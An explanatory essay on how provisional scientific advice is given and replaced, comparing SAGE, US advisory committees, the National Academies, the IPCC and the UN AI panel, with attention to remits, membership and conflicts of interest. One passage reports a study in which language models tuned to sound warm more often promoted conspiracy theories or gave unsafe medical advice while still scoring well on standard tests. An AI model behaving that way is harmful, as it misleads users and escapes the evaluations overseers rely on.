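# Standing scientific advice on frontier technology risk, and how provisional advice is used and replaced

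## What these advisory bodies do and why their advice is provisional

Governments often have to respond to a risk before scientists understand it. A new virus or a new kind of software can spread through a country within months, and research on its dangers usually takes longer. In the meantime, governments ask groups of experts for their best judgement based on the existing evidence. These groups advise on epidemics, climate, medicines, biotechnology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Much of their advice goes out of date, sometimes within weeks.

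The UK government put that expectation in writing during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 it began to publish the papers of SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises ministers in a crisis. The web page that collects them, *Scientific evidence supporting the government response to coronavirus (COVID-19)*, carries a notice that each paper was "the best assessment of the evidence at the time of writing" and that some of the information "may have been superseded at a later date". *The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explanatory note from the first months of the pandemic, states more firmly that some of the information "will have been superseded". Officials repeated the notice on individual papers. On a July 2020 paper by CO-CIN (2020), a clinical information network, they added that the author's conclusion might since have developed.

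So a paper in that collection can be sound and still be a bad guide to what to do now. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the publishing of the evidence and advice from SAGE* that nobody had encountered this virus before, so the early evidence had gaps that good science would fill over time.

Even well-informed advice about a changing risk can become outdated because people act on it. According to the minutes of the *Sixty-ninth SAGE meeting on Covid-19* (2020), held on 19 November, SAGE put R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, at 1.0 to 1.1 for the UK. SAGE used data up to 17 November and cautioned that the estimate did not yet fully reflect the restrictions England had introduced on 5 November. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of this kind describes the country as it was some days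 earlier, and it will no longer hold if the restrictions work.

Provisional advice, then, is advice that experts give on incomplete evidence, expecting that someone will review it.

### Standing bodies, emergency groups and consensus statements

A standing advisory body exists continuously, with members, rules and a secretariat in place before anyone asks it a question. An emergency-activated group meets for one emergency and stands down afterwards. SAGE is an emergency-activated group. Before Covid-19, the government had activated it with different experts each time for emergencies including the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the 2010 volcanic ash cloud and a reservoir at risk of bursting in 2019.

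In practice the two forms mix. SAGE drew on NERVTAG, a standing group on new respiratory viruses with 16 participants, and on subgroups of modellers and behavioural scientists. Officials also keep a register of experts between emergencies, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026). An emergency group can bring in exactly the specialists a crisis needs, but somebody has to notice the crisis and call them. That is easier with a flood than with a technology that improves a little every month, which is one argument for a standing body on AI, such as the panel the United Nations set up in 2025.

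These groups often produce a consensus statement, which is a dated text giving the view that a group of experts can jointly support on a stated question. Both the date and the question matter. SPI-M-O, a modelling subgroup of SAGE, issued a consensus statement on the new coronavirus dated 3 February 2020, and on the same day a separate consensus view on whether various interventions could delay a UK outbreak. *SAGE meetings, February 2020* (2022) lists a further SPI-M-O consensus statement on the virus among the papers for the meeting of 11 February. A minister given one of these statements without its date could not have known whether it was current.

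"Jointly support" is weaker than it may sound. The UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), describes its *Preliminary Report* as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point in it. In a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the writer complained that some witnesses had misunderstood what "consensus" meant in SAGE, whose essential task was to give decision makers a clear and accurate summary of current knowledge. Agreement can also be limited to a narrow question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises where AI researchers agree about what to study, and people can probably agree on that while disagreeing considerably about how large the dangers are.

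*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science of general-purpose AI, following a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. More than 100 experts gave guidance, but the chair takes ultimate responsibility for the text, which does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor. The report is therefore a synthesis of research rather than a consensus statement.

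### Assessing, recommending and deciding

Advisers assess evidence when they estimate how far a six-week lockdown would cut infections, and they recommend an action when they tell ministers that they should impose one. Only ministers can make that decision, and they may choose something else. In October 2020 the Northern Ireland Executive introduced a four-week "circuit breaker", a short lockdown, although its advisers had told it that six weeks were needed, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

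According to the government's note on SAGE, ministers are "not beholden" to the group and also weigh economic, social and environmental factors on which its scientists have no special authority. Ministers are therefore free to reject advice, but the Inquiry held that when they do, they need to understand clearly why they are doing so and what may follow. A local blog reposted this passage as East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

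Some bodies deliberately do only the first of these tasks. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This probably makes it easier for governments with opposed policies to accept the same account of the evidence, but a minister who reads such a report still needs someone to advise on what policy should follow.

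During the pandemic, UK politicians blurred the line from their side. The BBC, reporting on the Inquiry, recalled how often decision-makers spoke of "following the science", a phrase that wrongly suggests evidence alone can determine policy. Modellers can estimate deaths, hospital admissions and the length of restrictions under each option, but they cannot rank the options until someone has said how much each of those outcomes counts. The Inquiry found that SAGE gave high-quality advice at extreme pace, but that the advice was less effective because the government had not clearly stated its objectives. Some apparent failures of advice were therefore failures by the government to tell its advisers what it was trying to achieve.

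### Superseded advice and corrected advice

Superseded advice was reasonable when the experts gave it but was later replaced because the evidence or the situation changed, whereas corrected advice contained an error when it was published.

The UK's first approach to Covid-19 is an example of thinking that was later replaced. The government planned to slow the spread of the virus, relying on case estimates based on very limited testing. The Inquiry found that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher and that the approach risked overwhelming the health service. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

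The update log of the government's evidence page includes a very minor correction, in which officials fixed the author attribution of a paper from April 2020. The attribution had been wrong from the start, and the change had nothing to do with new knowledge about the virus. Fixing a faulty formula in a model would also be a correction, though the error would have worse consequences.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If new data overturned the advice, a government should ask how it could have had the data sooner, but if the experts made a mistake, it should ask who checked the work. The distinction also affects how experts behave, because if the public treats every replaced statement as a mistake, they have a reason to withhold advice until they are certain or to keep defending statements they no longer believe.

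In real cases it can be hard to tell whether advice changed to correct a mistake or to reflect new evidence. The same log records that officials "reissued" the SPI-M-O consensus statement for 22 July 2020 but gives no reason, so a reader cannot tell which it was. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the Inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer, the BBC reported. Key advisers admitted that they had underestimated how fast the virus spread and overestimated their own ability to control it. Better data could correct the underestimate, but the overconfidence looks more like an error that a sceptical colleague might have caught in February without new data.

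### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues, who build their report around the term, identify a risk in each choice. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait may leave society exposed. The UN panel emphasises the risk of delay, warning that by the time the evidence exists it might be too late for the decision. The two-sided version is more useful, because if only waiting carried a risk, it would always be better to act at once.

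March 2020 shows the harm that waiting can do. Containment of the virus had failed by 12 March, according to the Inquiry findings reported by the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, but the scientific experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It cites modelling, done in hindsight, which estimates that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The Inquiry also found that restrictions hurt vulnerable and disadvantaged people in foreseeable ways that governments had not adequately considered, so acting early on a mistaken estimate would have done harm too.

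One expert whom the Science Media Centre quoted on the SAGE papers proposed responding to a threat like Covid-19 by acting on the best available evidence, even if it is poor, but always making its strength clear. Making the strength of the evidence clear lets a government notice later that it ought to change course.

New technologies make the dilemma harder, partly because they have so little track record. Scientists facing a new virus can compare it with older ones, and by 10 February 2020 SAGE had a paper that listed planning assumptions for Covid-19 alongside those for influenza. General-purpose AI has no such predecessor. For risks from future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Tests before release are also a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which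 researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

The technology also changes while people are studying it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, about two months before their report appeared. If the rate the panel cites held, task lengths grew by roughly 20 to 40 per cent in those two months. Laws take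 even longer to change. Some rules treat models more strictly if training them took more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which may make those thresholds less effective.

SAGE participants received regular data from the health service and Public Health England, both public bodies, and a government short of data on infections could in principle test more people. With AI, companies hold much of what an adviser would want to know, including the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, the results of internal tests, and sometimes models more capable than any the public can use. The UN panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. To get more, a government has to persuade the companies or compel them by law, and by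 then the models have changed again. The Singapore Consensus asks policymakers to establish reporting by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to implement such measures, including incident reports and protections for whistleblowers, though Bengio and colleagues consider their practical usefulness still uncertain.

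### The working sequence

Advice passes through several steps and can go wrong at any of them. A government sets up the body with a remit and a rule for when it acts. It staffs the body with people who know the subject and whose interests do not bias the answer. Officials ask a question, ideally with a stated objective. The experts estimate the answer, then word it so that a minister can see how sure they are. Ministers decide, and the experts later revise or withdraw the statement, which usually means estimating again and sometimes asking a better question.

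In an emergency these steps follow one another quickly. SAGE first met formally on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, and the modellers' consensus statement followed twelve days later, on 3 February. Revision is the easiest step to miss, because it is due when attention has moved elsewhere. The UN panel wrote of AI that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". A group that stands down after its emergency can't make that commitment for itself, as a standing body can, so someone else needs to take over its papers.

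## Setting the legal basis, the remit and the trigger

SAGE could start work on Covid-19 only after someone with the authority to call it had done so, under rules that officials had written years earlier. The founders of an advisory body must decide who may put questions to it, whether it may raise its own, who publishes its answers and whether the government must respond.

The table compares four designs. SAGE answers to COBR, the meetings where ministers and officials run the UK government's response to a crisis. US agencies set up committees of outside experts under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The US National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the federal government under a charter from Congress. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 195 governments commission and approve assessments of climate research.

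| Design | Who may put a question | Can it start work itself? | Time to first product | Who controls publication | Must government reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | COBR, through officials | Its usual chair can call a precautionary meeting; subgroups can begin their own analyses | Days | The Government Office for Science, which may withhold sensitive material | No |
| Federal advisory committee | The agency, president or Congress, within a written charter | Only within the charter, and a federal official approves each agenda | Usually months for a new committee | Mostly open by law | Only to presidential committees, through a report to Congress |
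| National Academies | Federal agencies and Congress, and other sponsors | Yes, if the Academies pay | Days or weeks for a rapid consultation, often more than a year for a full study | The Academies | No |
| IPCC | Member governments, sometimes at the invitation of the UN climate talks | No, governments must agree the outline | 21 months for the first report, usually several years now | Member governments, who approve the summary line by line | No |

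### SAGE and its standing groups

SAGE grew out of ad hoc arrangements. During the 2001 foot and mouth epidemic, the government's chief scientific adviser set up a science group that met from March to November, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*. Otherwise, ministers took advice from specialist committees or directly from their chief scientific and medical advisers. They first used SAGE in 2009, for swine flu.

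SAGE still rests on guidance rather than its own act of Parliament. A government can therefore adapt it to a flood or a nuclear accident without new legislation, but can also reorganise the bodies around it during a crisis. Baroness Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes the government setting up new ministerial groups in mid-March 2020. Sir Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE, told her that until May it was less clear how scientific advice was reaching these groups.

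Under the Cabinet Office's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR can activate SAGE, and it does so when ministers need coordinated scientific advice for cross-departmental decisions in a major emergency. After consulting the Cabinet Office and the lead department, the Prime Minister's office decides whether to open COBR. SAGE therefore does not formally exist until a risk looks like a national emergency to politicians.

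The one exception is that the chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary SAGE" for an imminent or escalating risk that has not yet reached COBR, as Vallance did for the first Covid-19 meeting. An earlier version of the guidance, the Cabinet Office's *Enhanced SAGE Guidance*, did not include this option in its activation rules. Precautionary groups had already met on Zika in 2016 and Ebola in 2018, so the newer version mostly formalised existing practice. Another precautionary group met in 2024 over bird flu in the United States.

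All this still depends on one person judging that a meeting is worthwhile. In 2022, Research Professional News' *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has not been activated since Covid* reported that SAGE had not met since February, despite a new Omicron wave, an mpox outbreak and a heatwave. Independent Sage, a self-appointed group of scientists, kept meeting throughout. Other public bodies deal with heatwaves and outbreaks, so this doesn't prove the trigger failed. But an emergency-activated group has nothing to publish while it is stood down, and others can give advice in its place.

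Standing groups do part of the work between emergencies. SPI-M, the modelling group that became SPI-M-O during the pandemic, returned to advising the health department in 2022. Its terms of reference, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Scientific Pandemic Infections Group on Modelling (SPI-M)* (2025), allow participants to suggest topics, though the department expects most of the work to answer government requests. SPI-M may advise on pandemic planning but may not model a live outbreak for operational purposes unless SAGE activates SPI-M-O. The department also excluded questions of proportionality and value for money from SPI-M's remit, which keeps modellers within their expertise and leaves others to weigh trade-offs such as school closures against infections.

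NERVTAG, the standing group on respiratory viruses, had a protocol under which it would stand down in an emergency. Officials kept it going in 2020, and it took requests from SAGE, the health department and Public Health England. It was odd to plan to stand the group down even in a respiratory virus emergency, when its expertise would be needed. The planners presumably assumed that SAGE would absorb its experts.

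### Who asks the question

Officials had to learn how to use the arrangement. Requests went first through the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that supported COBR, and from May 2020 through a Covid-19 taskforce. Vallance told the Inquiry that some questions were too detailed for the available evidence, and the chair of NERVTAG found others too broad. Departments also approached subgroups directly, sometimes with deadlines that one subgroup chair called almost impossible. Hallett agreed with Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, that senior scientists and policymakers should have sorted all requests in one place from early on. Officials introduced a similar process in the summer of 2020.

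Handling requests in better order does not help if nobody asks the important question. John Edmunds, a modeller on SPI-M, told the Inquiry that the group was slow to model lockdown in detail because he was unsure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, he said that responding to requests tends to narrow the options, and that committee chairs might have asked whether they were answering the right questions. In the same piece, Mark Woolhouse argued for more autonomy because governments cannot always be trusted to ask the right questions.

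SAGE's subgroups had some freedom, and modellers often brought their own analyses to SPI-M-O without being asked. So a lack of permission to start work was probably not the main obstacle to modelling lockdown. The modellers' guess about what ministers would tolerate seems to have mattered more. A right of initiative is worth having, but experts also need to know that they may analyse unwelcome options.

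Scotland's Covid-19 advisory group made sparing use of its right to give unrequested advice. Its chair estimated that about 80 per cent of its advice answered government requests, and it gave unrequested advice on eight occasions, on subjects from testing to how to communicate risk. This record gives little sign that the group pursued its own agenda, which is the usual worry about letting advisers choose their topics.

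### Publication, replies and recent reform

The older SAGE guidance advised that it was often best to publish after the emergency. Ministers abandoned this approach in May 2020. The Institute for Government reports that from then on the government aimed to publish within a month of each meeting but did not always manage it. The 2024 guidance leaves the secretariat to publish "as and when appropriate", with exemptions for national security and for policy still under development. Early publication lets outside scientists find mistakes while the advice still matters. But the Cabinet Office argued in its 2026 response to the Inquiry that releasing advice on a novel emergency could sometimes cause harm, and left the decision to the government of the day.

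Nothing obliges ministers to answer SAGE. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, another British committee, has much more leverage, because regulations from 2009 require the health secretary in England to ensure that its recommendations are implemented as far as is reasonably practicable. That duty suits a committee with a narrow, repeated task, such as advising on who should receive a vaccine. It would be a strange rule for SAGE, because ministers have to weigh more than its scientific advice. A milder alternative would be to require ministers to reply in writing, with reasons if they reject the advice.

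SAGE's rules have changed little since 2024. The Cabinet Office, in *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) Guidance* (2024), called that December's version "not a substantive update" and promised a full review after the relevant parts of the Inquiry end. The one definite change it reported in March 2026 is that the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will be invited to observe from the start of an emergency. In 2020 no representative of the Welsh government attended until 11 February, partly because the first invitations went to an adviser whose remit did not include health. The government also undertook to publish SAGE's advice as soon as practicable, but set no deadline.

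### Federal advisory committees

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act because it thought advisory committees had multiplied and the public could see too little of what they did. The Act generally applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group to get collective advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. Before the committee meets, the agency must file a charter that gives the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its estimated cost and how often it expects to meet. The charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it or Congress has set a different term.

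Each committee has a designated federal officer, a government employee who approves the agenda, attends the meetings and can adjourn them. The agency ordinarily announces a meeting at least 15 days ahead, and the public may attend unless a legal exemption applies. Anyone can ask for the minutes and working papers. Outsiders can therefore follow how a committee reached its advice, which they could not do with SAGE in early 2020.

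The Act slows the creation of new committees. Agencies can shorten the notice period in exceptional circumstances, but writing a charter and clearing new members still takes time, so the Act favours committees that already exist. Its openness rules also have gaps. Subcommittees that report to a parent committee can usually meet in private, and an agency can avoid the Act by asking experts for their individual views instead of a joint one. An official in a hurry has a reason to do this, and then nobody has tested the advice in a group or in public.

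Expiry dates are meant to remove committees that are no longer useful. They also let a government drop an inconvenient committee without justifying its abolition. In August 2017 the Trump administration let the charter lapse for a 15-member committee that advised on making the US national climate assessment more useful. Some of its members regrouped with support from New York State and published their recommendations in 2019, but they no longer had any official standing with the agencies they were addressing.

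The government must reply only when a presidential advisory committee makes a public report. The president or a delegate then has a year to tell Congress what the administration proposes to do, or why it will do nothing. A year is too long for an epidemic, but the same requirement would work with a shorter deadline.

### The National Academies and rapid expert consultations

The National Academy of Sciences' 1863 charter requires it to investigate any scientific subject when a government department asks. Since 1997, a separate section of the Federal Advisory Committee Act has covered its committees. Agencies may not manage or control them, and the Academies must let the public comment on proposed members and hold evidence-gathering meetings in the open. The committees deliberate in private, so experts can change their minds without an audience, but readers don't see the argument that led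 to the conclusion.

In a full study, the sponsor and the Academies first agree on a written task. A committee then gathers evidence and drafts its findings, outside reviewers criticise the draft, and the Academies publish the result, often more than a year after the request. This was too slow for officials in March 2020. At the request of the White House science office and the health department, the Academies created a standing committee on emerging infectious diseases, which began issuing rapid expert consultations that month.

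A rapid expert consultation starts with a narrow question from an official. A few specialists write a short answer from existing evidence, and the Academies have it reviewed and publish it under the authors' names. On 1 April 2020, for example, the committee's chair answered a White House question about whether the virus could spread through conversation as well as coughs and sneezes. He wrote that research was limited but the available results were consistent with infectious particles in normal breath.

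The method saves time by omitting lengthy new analysis and policy recommendations, and by presenting the authors' own views rather than those of a full committee. It keeps review, which is probably right, because an error is worse than a slight delay. But an official has to know which narrow question to ask, and good answers about breath, surfaces and masks do not amount to a view on what the country should do.

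The model's dependence on sponsors is a weakness, because an agency that doesn't want an answer need not pay for one. The Academies can also fund reviews themselves, as they did in August 2025 after the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. They published that review in about six weeks, in time for the agency's public consultation. They could move that fast partly because decades of climate assessments already existed.

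### The IPCC and approval line by line

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Member governments agree the outline of each report and nominate experts. An elected bureau of scientists selects the authors from these nominees. The authors draft chapters and revise them through rounds of review by other experts and by governments. A full cycle takes six to seven years.

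At the end, government delegates and lead authors meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and every sentence needs consensus. Delegates may propose different wording, but the authors check that it remains consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without negotiating their wording. The authors can therefore keep false statements out of the summary, but a government that keeps objecting can also have accurate ones left out.

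In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions, because the groupings might have affected how the climate negotiations divided obligations among countries. The figures stayed in the longer report, where fewer ministers would see them.

In exchange, a government that has approved every sentence finds it awkward to dispute the science later. The protection has limits. Countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference invited the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C, which it did in October 2018. At the climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not agree to "welcome" the report, although governments had approved its summary two months before. The conference instead welcomed the report's timely completion.

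Even that special report, quick by IPCC standards, took nearly three years from the invitation. Governments also control the timetable, and through 2024 and 2025 they repeatedly failed to agree on when the main reports of the current cycle should appear. This design works tolerably well for climate because the basic findings change slowly. A summary of a fast-moving subject could be out of date before the delegates approved it.

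### Standing capacity or a group convened after the event

The best evidence for standing capacity comes from early 2020. NERVTAG held an extraordinary meeting on the new virus on 13 January, nine days before SAGE first met about it. Wales set up its technical advisory cell on 27 February, and the cell's head suggested to the Inquiry that having it earlier could have changed the reaction from January onwards. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for its ministers until 27 April, partly because the scientist who founded the group had been ill.

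People who already know one another also work together sooner. Hallett found that NERVTAG and the modellers cooperated well. But the behavioural scientists' group had only just been reconvened, and a co-chair of SPI-M-O described its links with them as "non-existent initially".

None of this shows that an earlier meeting would have produced an earlier lockdown. Public Health Wales was a standing body with the relevant expertise, but the Welsh government did not consult it adequately in January and February. It normally communicated with ministers only through the chief medical officer. A standing body that cannot reach decision-makers may know about a danger for weeks without influencing what they do.

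Standing bodies also tend to prepare for the threat their founders had in mind. The "I" in SPI-M used to stand for influenza and now stands for infections. Woolhouse pointed out that threat assessments had regularly included coronaviruses while UK planning stayed focused on flu. SAGE, by contrast, could change its participants as the questions changed.

Keeping people ready for an emergency that may not come also costs money. Northern Ireland's Public Health Agency lost experienced staff in the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, and a medical official warned in February 2020 that it had less capacity than during swine flu in 2009. Because the agency still existed, anyone counting institutions would have thought Northern Ireland was prepared.

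SAGE was built for short emergencies and met 105 times in two years, with more than 350 scientists contributing, many of them unpaid. That is hard to defend as a way to follow a risk that lasts for years. SPI-M is now a modest group that meets between emergencies and can expand when SAGE calls on it. This arrangement costs less than a permanent SAGE and is quicker than starting from nothing, but the call still has to come from outside the group.

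## Choosing members and protecting independence

An advisory body needs members who know the subject, can spare the time and do not stand to gain from its advice. Few people meet all three conditions. Those who know most about a new vaccine or AI model have often worked for the company that makes it, and experts without such ties may never have seen the company's data.

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal stake that could influence an expert's judgement. It can do harm even if it doesn't affect that judgement. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a worldwide network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias may undermine a report no matter how competent the panel was.

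### Appointment, terms and pay

SAGE had no fixed membership during Covid-19. Officials invited people to suit the agenda, so some attended often and others only once. Participants included virologists, modellers, psychologists, the chief veterinary officer and Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, who took part in a personal capacity as a data scientist. But if officials overlooked a relevant discipline, nobody from that field would be at the meeting to tell them.

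The UN decided in advance what mix of members it wanted on its AI panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The selectors looked first for expertise in AI and related fields, then for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. They chose 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two people of any one nationality. The General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

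Governments had disagreed about how much say they should have in the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Countries with few AI researchers probably had reason to worry that selecting members without government involvement would favour applicants from countries with many.

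Overlapping terms preserve a body's experience and make it harder for one government to replace all the members. Proposed wording for the UN resolution, set out in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), would have given the first group of experts two years to stagger appointments. Instead, all 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, so the whole panel could change at once.

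Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, reports that a UN official told reporters the members are unpaid. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that most members attended two or three meetings a week (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). A researcher at Google or a well-funded university can probably do this unpaid work on their employer's time, but a freelance researcher or a doctor in an understaffed hospital may have to refuse.

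The British government faced the same problem with SAGE. It eventually gave the most affected universities a flat-rate sum to cover key participants' other duties until at least March 2021. This gave the experts more time, but by then many had been doing two jobs for most of a year.

### Declaring interests

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) places the rules of international bodies on a range from full publication to confidential review.

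The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, so a journalist or a rival company can look for omissions. Staff also compare the declaration with the task before the expert takes part. Someone currently employed by a drug company generally cannot help assess medicines, but the agency can still call that person as an expert witness, who answers questions and has no part in the conclusions.

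The World Health Organization asks experts to declare their interests before a meeting. Its staff then decide whether each person may take part fully, partly or not at all, and disclose relevant interests to the other participants and in the report. This process works only if the disclosure comes early enough to affect how people read the advice. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, WHO kept secret the names of the emergency committee members advising its director-general, arguing that this shielded them from outside pressure. It released the names and their interests only after the pandemic ended in August 2010. By then journalists had reported that some experts who helped write earlier WHO flu guidance had taken money from makers of antiviral drugs, so few critics had any reason to accept WHO's explanation, even if it was sincere.

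The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review pointed out that it had none. Its experts fill in confidential forms, and a standing committee oversees the policy. The policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, so a scientist with a firm view on climate change has a conflict only if they stand to gain from it. Experts may answer more fully because the forms are confidential, for instance about a spouse's job or a job offer not yet public. But outsiders can't see the forms, so they have to trust the committee.

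Public declarations seem the best way to handle conflicts of interest in a subject with a lot of money in it, because people who already distrust an institution will not be reassured by its private checks on itself. Declarations reduce members' privacy, and some good candidates will decline to serve. Publishing a conflict also does not remove it, so somebody must have the power to keep an expert out of a discussion and be willing to use it against a distinguished colleague.

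### SAGE's unpublished membership and Independent SAGE

In early 2020, the UK government did not publish the names of SAGE's participants. Officials argued that secrecy protected the experts and kept lobbyists away, but outsiders could not tell which disciplines were missing or whether political staff attended. In April the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings. The government replied that he had gone to understand the science and had occasionally asked questions. Outsiders could not check this because the minutes were also unpublished.

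Sir David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, then assembled Independent SAGE, which held its first meeting on 4 May 2020 and streamed it online. That day the government published a list of SAGE's participants. Journalists and members of parliament had also been asking for the list, so the rival group was only part of the reason for its release.

Independent SAGE took questions in public and recommended policies outright. It opposed reopening English schools on 1 June and later called for the country to try to eliminate the virus. Some of its members also advised the government, including the psychologists Susan Michie and Stephen Reicher, who sat on SAGE's behavioural subgroup.

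The group met a demand for open argument, much of which the government could have met itself by publishing the list in February. The group's name suggested a less compromised version of the official body, but its founders had chosen its members without any public process. It was independent of ministers but not neutral about what they should do. When the two bodies disagreed, the public could not easily tell whether their members had read the evidence differently or wanted different things.

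Openness also exposed the experts to abuse. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats, and that the police had suggested they leave home for a few days. The government offered SAGE's experts personal security and wellbeing support. It also asked permission before naming anyone, and eight participants in the social care subgroup and four in the behavioural subgroup did not give it. Letting individuals opt out seems a better answer to threats than hiding the whole list, although the public cannot check an anonymous adviser's interests. Where names are public, the body that recruits the experts ought to arrange their protection before any threats are made.

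### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. Once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts its recommendations, most private health insurers must pay for the vaccines, and a federal programme uses the committee's decisions to choose which ones to supply to children who could not otherwise afford them.

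On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee. He argued that persistent conflicts of interest had made it a rubber stamp for vaccines. His department gave as a second reason that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Members served overlapping terms to make it hard for one administration to appoint a majority, but this gave no protection once the secretary decided to remove people before their terms ended.

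The evidence for the first reason was weak. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that August that the share of members reporting a conflict of interest had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024. Members with a conflict already had to abstain from the relevant votes. If Kennedy had thought particular members were compromised, he could have removed them and published his reasons.

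He named eight replacements two days later. One withdrew before the first meeting, during the required review of members' finances. Several of the others had publicly criticised Covid-19 vaccines, and two had worked as paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Rules that cover only money from manufacturers would miss that kind of interest, which should also be declared.

In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, leaving the decision to parents and doctors when the mother had tested negative. The next month the CDC cut the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating all children against from 17 to 11, without waiting for the committee to vote.

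Others stopped following the official advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, and groups of states, including one led by California, Oregon and Washington, began issuing joint recommendations. As with Independent SAGE, people who no longer trusted the official body set up an alternative. The effects were probably more serious in the United States, because parents, pharmacists and insurers had to choose between competing instructions.

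The Academy and other medical groups had sued in July 2025, at first over changes to Covid-19 vaccine advice and later over the committee itself. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended 13 new members' appointments, the reconstituted committee's votes, and the January changes to the childhood schedule. He found that the government had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires an agency to keep a committee's membership fairly balanced. The health department said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling.

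The ruling came nine months after the dismissals and rested mainly on how Kennedy had chosen the replacements. His power to dismiss members is harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that the health secretary could remove members of a different panel, on preventive medicine, at will. A body that needs to survive a hostile minister therefore needs a written rule that limits removal to stated causes, such as misconduct or an undeclared interest. But the rule would also keep a member who is merely bad at the job in place until their term ends.

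### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

No single government can dismiss the UN panel. The doubts about its independence concern technology companies, donors and the UN itself. Tucker and colleagues published their criticism of the panel in July 2026, a week after its first report. The panel had named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It did not disclose how much each gave or any conditions attached, and it published no declarations of interest by individual members.

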